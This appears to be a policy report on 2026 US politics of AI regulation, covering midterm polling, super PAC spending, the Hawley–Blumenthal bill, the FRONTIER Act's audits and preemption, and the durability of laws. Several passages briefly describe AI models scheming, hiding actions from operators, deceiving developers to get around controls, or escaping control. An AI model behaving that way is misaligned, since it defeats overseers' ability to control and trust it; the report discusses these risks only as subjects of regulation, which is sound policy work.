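The 2026 campaign gives weaker evidence about AI, because nobody assigned the cues at random. Trump gave his supporters a clear cue when he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have data centres. Yet most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, according to exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*.

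Many Republicans did not follow Trump on data centres, but they may be more willing to follow him on model testing. People can judge a data centre by the noise, the traffic or their electricity bills. They can't judge from experience whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they have to rely more on leaders and experts.

### Divisions inside each party

Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and his former adviser David Sacks took a similar view of regulation. Other Republicans want binding rules. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models before release, and Steve Bannon's group also wants tests and government approval. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related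 risks. Talking Points Memo notes that many Republican candidates had distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction by Election Day.

Democrats are divided too. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, has called for a national ban on data centres, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. Such a ban would come close to pausing AI development, because developers need more computing power to train larger models. Lori Trahan and Scott Peters, who sponsor the FRONTIER Act, would instead let development continue while licensed auditors supervise it. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, puts more weight on "preserving American innovation and competitiveness".

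Supporters of a pause and supporters of audits disagree in large part about how much testing can achieve. Audits make sense if specialists can find a model's dangerous abilities before release and developers can fix them. Slowing development looks more attractive if models are improving faster than the tests, or if companies can get around an auditor's findings. Some Democrats care more about corporate power than about either remedy. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) quotes Senator Ed Markey saying that technology executives "are going to need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas to come.

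These divisions make a cross-party coalition possible. On testing before release, Hawley is closer to many Democrats than to Trump. But Republicans and Democrats who distrust technology companies can still disagree about which agency should supervise them and how much power it should have.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

People with a stake in AI funded both sides of the argument over regulation, mainly through super PACs. These political committees can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate that spending with candidates.

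Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. Public First says it spent more than $63 million.

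Their results are hard to compare. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress. When NDTV Profit published its report, 41 had won and two races were still undecided, but many of the winners were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Public First supported 17 candidates, and ten won.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked only at competitive races. By the morning after the election, the side that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs supported had lost nine of the 12 races called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White's count doesn't separate AI money from cryptocurrency money, and the main cryptocurrency group alone spent $166 million in the election. The count therefore shows that spending did not protect candidates in a strong Democratic year, but not that support for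 AI companies made them lose.

The two AI networks concentrated on primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and money can make more difference. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, while Public First spent $15 million to help him.

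Bores lost, but the victory hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman backed out of giving the group another $25 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, later said he would not donate again. The group also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

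Both networks sought allies in both parties, so people who study AI politics professionally did not treat AI as one party's issue. Leading the Future has a Republican arm and a Democratic arm, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Public First also supported candidates from both parties, but several of the Republicans it backed lost.

The larger personal donations were more one-sided. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, while Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to Miller and colleagues. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas alone. These donors have many interests besides AI, but their spending gives Democrats a reason to treat the AI industry as part of the opposition. In Colorado, insurers and civil rights groups similarly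 brought existing party loyalties into a debate about software.

### Did AI decide votes?

AI was unpopular in November 2026, but probably few people chose a candidate because of it. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%, in a post-election survey by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

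The findings are compatible because the questions differed. A voter can name many "major factors", and roughly nine in ten said government corruption was one. When CBS News asked for the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Buchanan's question seems to have measured priority similarly.

In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to support the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and supporting Democrats remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't prove that the issue won votes for Democrats, because some people may have turned against data centres after hearing Democratic candidates criticise them.

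Local ballot measures test opinion more directly, because voters decided on data centres without having to choose a party. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Even so, such consistent results would be hard to explain if only Democrats had objected.

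### Will AI safety go the way of climate change and guns?

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how issues move beyond the control of experts. Most of the time, a small circle of agencies, congressional committees and interest groups manages an issue as a technical matter, and policy changes gradually. A disaster, a new story in the media or a social movement can then draw in party leaders and the public, after which policy can change suddenly.

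AI has largely moved from expert debate into mass politics. In 2023 a few officials, researchers and companies dominated the discussion of frontier risks. By late 2026 voters had seen a series of AI-enabled hacks, and candidates were making data centres central to their campaigns. But an issue can enter mass politics without splitting the parties. Data centres became a mass political issue in 2026, and majorities in both parties opposed building them nearby.

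Gun control did split the parties. Until the late 1970s, policymakers and experts mostly treated it as a matter of crime prevention. At the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention in Cincinnati, activists who wanted to fight gun control took over from leaders who cared more about hunting and conservation. Defending gun rights later became part of Republican identity. State laws diverged too, with some states letting people carry guns without a permit and others letting courts temporarily take guns from people they consider dangerous.

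The AI industry has plenty of money but no equivalent of the NRA's membership, which weakens the comparison with guns, at least for now. Nearly half of voters use AI at least monthly, according to the Fox News poll, but few of them are likely to see that as part of their identity.

Climate change is a closer comparison. Like AI, it involves powerful companies, harms that lie partly in the future, and dangers that voters must rely on experts to judge. In 2008 both main presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a cap on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits, but only eight House Republicans voted for such a system in 2009. Agreement that there was a problem broke down over a proposal that would impose large costs. Jacobson and colleagues saw a similar pattern when state AI bills went beyond disclosure.

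The data centre fight could also tie AI to climate politics. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported growing public concern about AI's environmental effects. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely to prioritise environmental harm, while Republicans were more likely to choose economic growth and competition with China. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that after the election Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, publicised a poll giving Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. If voters come to see AI regulation as an environmental cause, Republicans who might otherwise support tests for biological weapons could reject those too.

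AI may polarise the parties less than climate has, for two reasons. Safety tests for frontier models would directly bind a handful of developers, whereas a cap on emissions would raise energy prices for almost everyone. And in the AP-NORC poll, taken a month before the election, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

Some cooperation might survive polarisation. Gun policy is polarised, for example, yet both parties' voters widely support keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. A few AI safety measures might keep similar support. Whether those measures would be enough depends on how dangerous frontier models become and how many safeguards the models need.

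### Can anyone keep AI safety out of party politics?

People who want to keep AI safety out of party politics have suggested separating it from older disputes, especially those over race and bias. The Idaho case supports this advice, but it also shows what a bill can lose, because the sponsor won unanimous support by dropping the requirement to show that the software was fair. Bills on frontier risks may lose less, since a test for biological weapons has little to do with discrimination. But advocates who distance themselves from people worried about bias could lose allies they need to pass a bill.

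Another suggestion is to give politicians shared evidence. Standard tests could show what models can do, and developers could report accidents to a confidential database like the one pilots use. The ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. Scientists found clear evidence of damage, chemical companies could sell substitutes, and the Senate voted unanimously in 1988 to approve a treaty limiting the harmful chemicals. But the parties divided over climate change despite strong scientific evidence. Evidence seems to work better when acting on it costs little, and safety rules that delay a valuable model may be expensive for frontier developers.

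Expert forums are supposed to settle basic standards before politicians take sides. Governments tried this with international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between 2023 and 2025. Such forums can help experts agree, but Vance's speech in Paris showed that they can't stop a politician from using the event to send a partisan cue.

The larger obstacle is that AI is now an issue that wins votes, or at least politicians think it is. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, predicted in a syndicated report on NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they fear pro-AI spending. This fear could unite the parties as easily as divide them. If Republicans decide that defending the industry hurt them in 2026, more of them may do as Donalds did, and the parties could compete to regulate AI more strictly. If Republicans rally behind Trump instead,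 opposing AI rules could become a test of party loyalty.

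## What has Congress been able to agree on?

Congress has agreed to fund AI research, to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and to reject a ban on state AI laws. Members of both parties have worked since 2023 on safety rules for the companies that build frontier models, but neither chamber had passed any by early December 2026. The proposals have become more precise. In 2024, leading senators agreed only that Congress should look into testing models before release. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 specifies which developers must hire auditors and how many hours they have to report an accident.

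### The Senate forums and the 2024 report

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, tried to build agreement before anyone wrote a bill. He worked with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Between September and December they held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from company executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. One forum dealt with loss of control and other catastrophes, and another with national security.

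The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. They were less specific about frontier risks. They encouraged committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation of a model before its release, but did not propose an answer.

In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bipartisan bill that would have established the AI Safety Institute in law. The full Senate never voted on it, and Republicans won control of the chamber that November. If the bill had become law, abolishing the institute would have required another act of Congress. The forums had given senators plenty of expert advice, but they had not set a deadline or produced a draft law.

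### The vote against a ban on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Republicans used budget reconciliation to avoid a filibuster, and because reconciliation is limited to budget measures, Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband grants.

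Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. She then changed her mind and proposed removing it altogether. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

Senators' support for state regulation is weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose. Republican leaders then tried to add a block on state AI laws to that year's defence bill but dropped it in December, according to Ars Technica's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

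### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days after it becomes law to start standardised tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some of the tests would be classified. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has scientists who can do classified work.

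The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, this term includes loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a model hides what it is doing from the people who run it.

Developers would have to take part in the programme before releasing a model or face fines of at least $1 million a day, but the model would not have to pass the programme's tests. The department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, so lawmakers would decide later what to do about a model that did badly.

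The bill is stricter than most of its rivals and offers developers no protection from state laws in return. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year after introducing it. They argued that recent hacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

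### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. In an article that day, they argued that AI policy can only be "built to last if it's written by both parties" (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The draft covered topics from AI literacy to international standards. For many companies, the most important part was its rules on frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers would have had to disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents and undergo independent verification, and employees who raised concerns would have been protected. The draft would also have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. In exchange, developers would have gained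 three years of protection from state laws.

The draft met objections from several sides. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 opposing the three-year preemption, which they expected technology companies to "weaponize" in court against other state laws.

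On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They left out CAISI's funding and the protection for employees. They also removed the three-year limit, so the new bill's preemption has no end date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, later objected to the original limit, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies more strongly to preemption with no end date.

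### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Under the FRONTIER Act, larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional, heavier duties. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, including any risk assessments; report critical safety incidents |
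| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from models in internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safeguards continuously |

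A safety framework is a document that explains how a company identifies catastrophic risks, how much risk it will accept, and how it decides whether to release a model. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation.

The duties to assess risk cover models that a company uses only internally. A developer may use a model for months before selling it, and during that time the model could escape the developer's control or help an employee steal secrets.

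One weakness of the bill is that it lets the Commerce Department raise the size thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, some of those models could fall below 10^26 operations, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

### How the auditors would work

The annual audit would check whether a large developer follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The licensed verification organisations would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough.

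Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, which is only partly a technical question.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its testing methods to the Commerce Department and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete.

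At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the department at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will address any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the plan is enough. The public would see a version with trade secrets and security details removed.

The bill requires the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it has no separate fine for a developer that rejects a verifier's advice. The main sanction is for extreme cases. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

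Supporters like this division of labour. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the bill uses private specialists' expertise while the government sets the licensing standards and steps in only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

The arrangement still depends on a capable government office. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, license the verifiers and read the incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. That line lets the secretary of commerce choose the official without a Senate vote, and the bill funds the office only through large developers' registration fees.

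An administration that disliked the law could also delay its most important requirement. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the under secretary licensing the first one that can take on the work. If the under secretary licensed nobody, the requirement would never take effect.

### Incident reports and emergency orders

The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

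- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The reports would be confidential, though state attorneys general could ask to receive them. Members of the public could also report incidents. Starting by January 2028, the department would send Congress a yearly summary that did not identify the companies.

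Another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require similar reports but allow seven days to file them. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, giving particular weight to their capabilities. The bill could therefore cover a small but dangerous model that falls below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding that the danger remained. Anyone who broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

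The same section would bar every federal official, including the president, from using any other power to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would gain protection from improvised bans, and a court could review a final order. But a president who thought the commerce secretary was moving too slowly could not order another agency to act.

### Why preemption is the price of a deal

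Congress needs Republican votes to impose new duties on AI developers, and many Republicans are reluctant to regulate AI. A single national rulebook gives those Republicans a reason to support a bill. It also gives developers a reason to accept a federal law, because they would still have to follow state laws if Congress passed nothing.

Three states have set different rules for AI developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names all three as targets of the bill's preemption clause.

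The clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, decide which AI systems their agencies buy, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. State attorneys general could sue developers that broke the federal rules, but the US attorney general could take over a case.

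On paper, developers would face stricter rules in most respects than they do now. The 72-hour deadline would apply nationwide, audits would probably start sooner than in Illinois, and verifiers would judge the quality of safeguards as well as compliance. So someone who cares mainly about frontier risks has a good reason to accept the trade.

But the bill's wording makes the trade riskier than it looks. It sets no start date for preemption, so state laws could lose force as soon as the president signed the bill, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. California might argue that SB 53 survives because its obligations are not "new", but the sponsors' summary would count against that argument in court.

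The preemption clause also protects smaller developers, because it covers anyone who builds an AI model. But the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, so a company with a smaller model would have none, and states could not make it report catastrophic risks either.

The industry's case for a single rulebook is stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Most of the state bills don't address catastrophic risk. Only three states regulate frontier safety, and the companies they regulate can afford lawyers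 to handle the different rules.

### Trump's attempt to preempt without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, soon after Republicans dropped preemption from the defence bill. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" without a new federal body to write AI rules.

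On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt some state laws, such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

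The pressure may have had some effect even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, while suits from the Justice Department and xAI were pending. But business groups had been fighting the law since 2024, so the suits may not have been decisive.

A clearer example is Utah, where Fiefia proposed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a state House committee without opposition. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate calling it "an unfixable bill", and it did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI did not stop Republican voters from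 supporting him.

The order did not stop the largest states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, and Illinois passed its law in 2026.

These results affect what Congress can agree on. If Trump could remove state laws through lawsuits and threats, developers would have little reason to accept federal duties in exchange for preemption. Each new state law on frontier AI makes developers more willing to bargain. So supporters of federal regulation benefit from states' ability to act, even if they plan to give it up in a deal.

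### The Senate talks of September 2026

The Senate's most promising negotiations took place in September 2026, after a series of AI hacking incidents and public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Cruz was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Thune and Klobuchar had sponsored an AI accountability bill together in 2023.

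The group had unusual power to get a bill passed because Cruz ran the relevant committee and Thune decided what reached the Senate floor. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that there was still no agreement. He said his committee now could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

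The senators had not introduced a bill, so nobody outside the talks could check how strict it would be or how it would affect state laws.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" controlled by companies, not the government. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* on September 16 that he planned to seek unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate but fails if one senator objects. Kennedy thought passing a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably during the lame-duck session too. In the House, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, have a similar proposal.

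A kill switch is easy to agree on because it sounds simple and leaves companies in charge. It would help if a developer noticed a dangerous model in time and still controlled the computers running it. But it would do little if someone had stolen the model's weights, or if a criminal was using the model to plan an attack without the developer's knowledge.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, indicated that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and argued that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees during the summer but none had reached the floor. A bill can have support from both parties in committee and still not get a floor vote, because the majority's leaders control the schedule.

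### What the parties have tried alone

Neither party has done better by itself. Republicans tried to block state AI laws through a budget bill but failed in a Senate they controlled. Senate Democrats proposed an AI Safety Board, but Cruz blocked their bill.

Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may become another one-party effort. On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won the House, she published a summary of a new version that would set a federal minimum instead of preempting stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

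Trahan's changes would fix several problems in the original. SB 53 would stay in force while companies waited for federal duties to start, and states could respond if federal enforcement was weak. But a federal floor gives developers much less, because a company that operates nationwide would still have to meet the strictest state's requirements, as it does now.

Courts might also struggle to apply a floor. Suppose a state requires faster incident reports than federal law but weaker audits. A judge would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one requirement at a time.

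Trahan probably no longer needs Obernolte to pass a bill in the House, where Democrats will have more than 40 votes beyond what they need. She still needs Republicans in the Senate, who may reject terms that please House Democrats.

From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and subpoena company records without any Republican votes. But the party has not settled who will lead its work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee chairs oppose one because they want to keep control of the subject. In the Senate, Schumer won re-election as Democratic leader on December 1 against Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

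Cross-party work has also continued. In November, House members founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and one Republican, Moran. More than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when AI systems fail.

### How many votes a law would need in 2027

Lau and colleagues count 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, which leaves three seats unassigned. The table is calculated as if every member votes and all Democrats vote together.

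| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |

If Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. Democrats may not all vote the same way, since some want to pause AI development and others worry about innovation. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed to end debate or override a veto.

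Finding four Republican senators to support a bill looks possible. Hawley supports mandatory government tests, Kennedy wants a kill switch, and Cruz has spent months negotiating. But a bill strong enough for Hawley might be too strong for Cruz, and one that consists mainly of Kennedy's kill switch would disappoint most Democrats.

Trump's position matters more than any senator's, because a bill he is willing to sign needs far fewer Republican votes. His record is mixed. He called warnings about AI a hoax in September 2026, and in his March framework he opposed creating a new rulemaking body, which the FRONTIER Act comes close to doing. But he signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity just before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, and he badly wants a national standard that overrides state laws.

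So Democrats may have to choose between a bill with full preemption, which Trump might sign, and a bill with a floor, which would probably need enough votes to override his veto. The first seems more likely to become law in 2027 or 2028. Its value would depend on fixing the timing of preemption and ensuring that the duty to hire verifiers starts even if the Commerce Department is slow to act.

Congress could also put a few frontier safety measures into the annual defence bill, as it plans to do with chip exports. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to stop them, and Congress overrode him when he did that in his first term. This route suits narrow measures that the armed services committees and party leaders already accept, such as a statutory basis for CAISI. The House Science Committee (2026) has drafted a provision directing the secretary of commerce to establish a "Center for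 AI Security and Innovation" within 60 days. Congress would need a separate provision to require developers to give the center anything to test.

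## Do policies backed by both parties last longer, and is the wait worth it?

Policies that both parties back probably last longer, but the evidence is weaker than politicians often assume. Congress frequently rewrites laws that broad coalitions passed, and presidents leave most of their predecessors' executive orders in place. Even if a bipartisan law lasts longer, someone worried about frontier risks might prefer a less durable measure that starts sooner.

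Much of the research uses survival analysis to estimate how long a law or order lasts before someone changes or cancels it. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how long patients live with an illness. Some studies count any amendment as the end of a law, even one that strengthens it, while others count only repeals.

### What happens to laws after they pass

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied which significant laws Congress later amends and found that those passed under divided government were less stable. Government is divided when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress, so each can usually block the other. Laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, unified ones, which is evidence against the idea that compromise makes laws last.

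They argue that a unified coalition can write the policy it wants and protect it from later changes. A mixed coalition may leave both sides partly dissatisfied, which gives each a reason to reopen the deal once it gains seats. Any AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would come from a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, so it would be the less stable kind.

But an amendment can also strengthen a law. If Congress passed a modest audit requirement in 2027 and made it stricter in 2030, the original law would be short-lived by this measure, even though most people who want AI regulation would be pleased.

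Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress often ended or restructured these programmes, contrary to the common belief that government programmes never die, and that funding also changed a good deal. They argue that a Congress is most likely to end, cut or transform a programme when its party make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created the programme.

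This supports bipartisanship indirectly. If both parties backed a programme at the start, a change of majority should put fewer opponents in charge of it. But the comparison is between whole Congresses, so it can't show whether a programme that won votes from both parties did better than one that didn't.

Repeals are rarer and more dramatic. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes how the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead used old newspapers and reference books to list major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently come to power after a long time in the minority.

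The two conditions reinforced each other. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after decades spent mostly in the minority. For a party in that position, a one-standard-deviation rise in unity roughly tripled the estimated probability of repeal (an increase of 208%). Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

Suppose Republicans won back both chambers in 2028. Counting the House and Senate separately, they would have been in the minority six times out of ten over the previous five Congresses, compared with nine out of ten when they took control in 1995. So they would have some pent-up demand for repeal, but less than in 1995. Whether they repealed an AI law would depend heavily on whether they agreed with each other about AI, and they currently don't.

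The Affordable Care Act shows how much a party's unity matters when it tries to repeal a law. The act passed in 2010 with no Republican votes. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and budget reconciliation would have let them repeal much of the law with a simple majority in the Senate. They failed, and Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* attributes this partly to disagreements among Republicans about health care.

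A one-party law can therefore survive if its opponents can't agree on what to do instead. The health law also had millions of beneficiaries who would have noticed its loss, whereas a rule requiring a few companies to hire auditors would have no such group behind it.

The best evidence for compromise is *The roots of legislative durability* (Whyman, 2016), a doctoral thesis that tracks 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012 to see how long each lasted. The most durable provisions had usually gone through long deliberation and more than one committee in each chamber. Congress also tended to already have experience in the policy area, to allow open amendment, to keep unrelated matters out of the bill, and to vote before the last moments of a session.

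These results are discouraging for two of the easiest ways to pass an AI law: attaching it to the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated provisions, and rushing it through a lame-duck session. Congress also has little experience in regulating AI developers. But these are only tendencies. The National AI Initiative Act became law as part of a defence bill two days before that Congress ended, and it is still in force.

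Whyman concludes that substantive compromise helps laws last, which seems to contradict Maltzman and Shipan. But Maltzman and Shipan compared the coalitions behind major laws, while many of Whyman's measures describe how carefully Congress worked on a bill. Bipartisan support and careful work, such as months of hearings, don't always go together. For an AI law, careful drafting may matter as much as the number of Republican votes.

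### Presidents revoke fewer orders than one might expect

Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and later presidents have revoked about a quarter of them. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party.

These figures make orders look more durable than they are. Many orders dealt with routine matters, and some remained in force long after they stopped mattering. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete or inactive orders at once. A president can also ignore an inherited order without revoking it. A new president was likely to notice Order 14110 because it was recent, prominent and closely associated with the opponent he had campaigned against.

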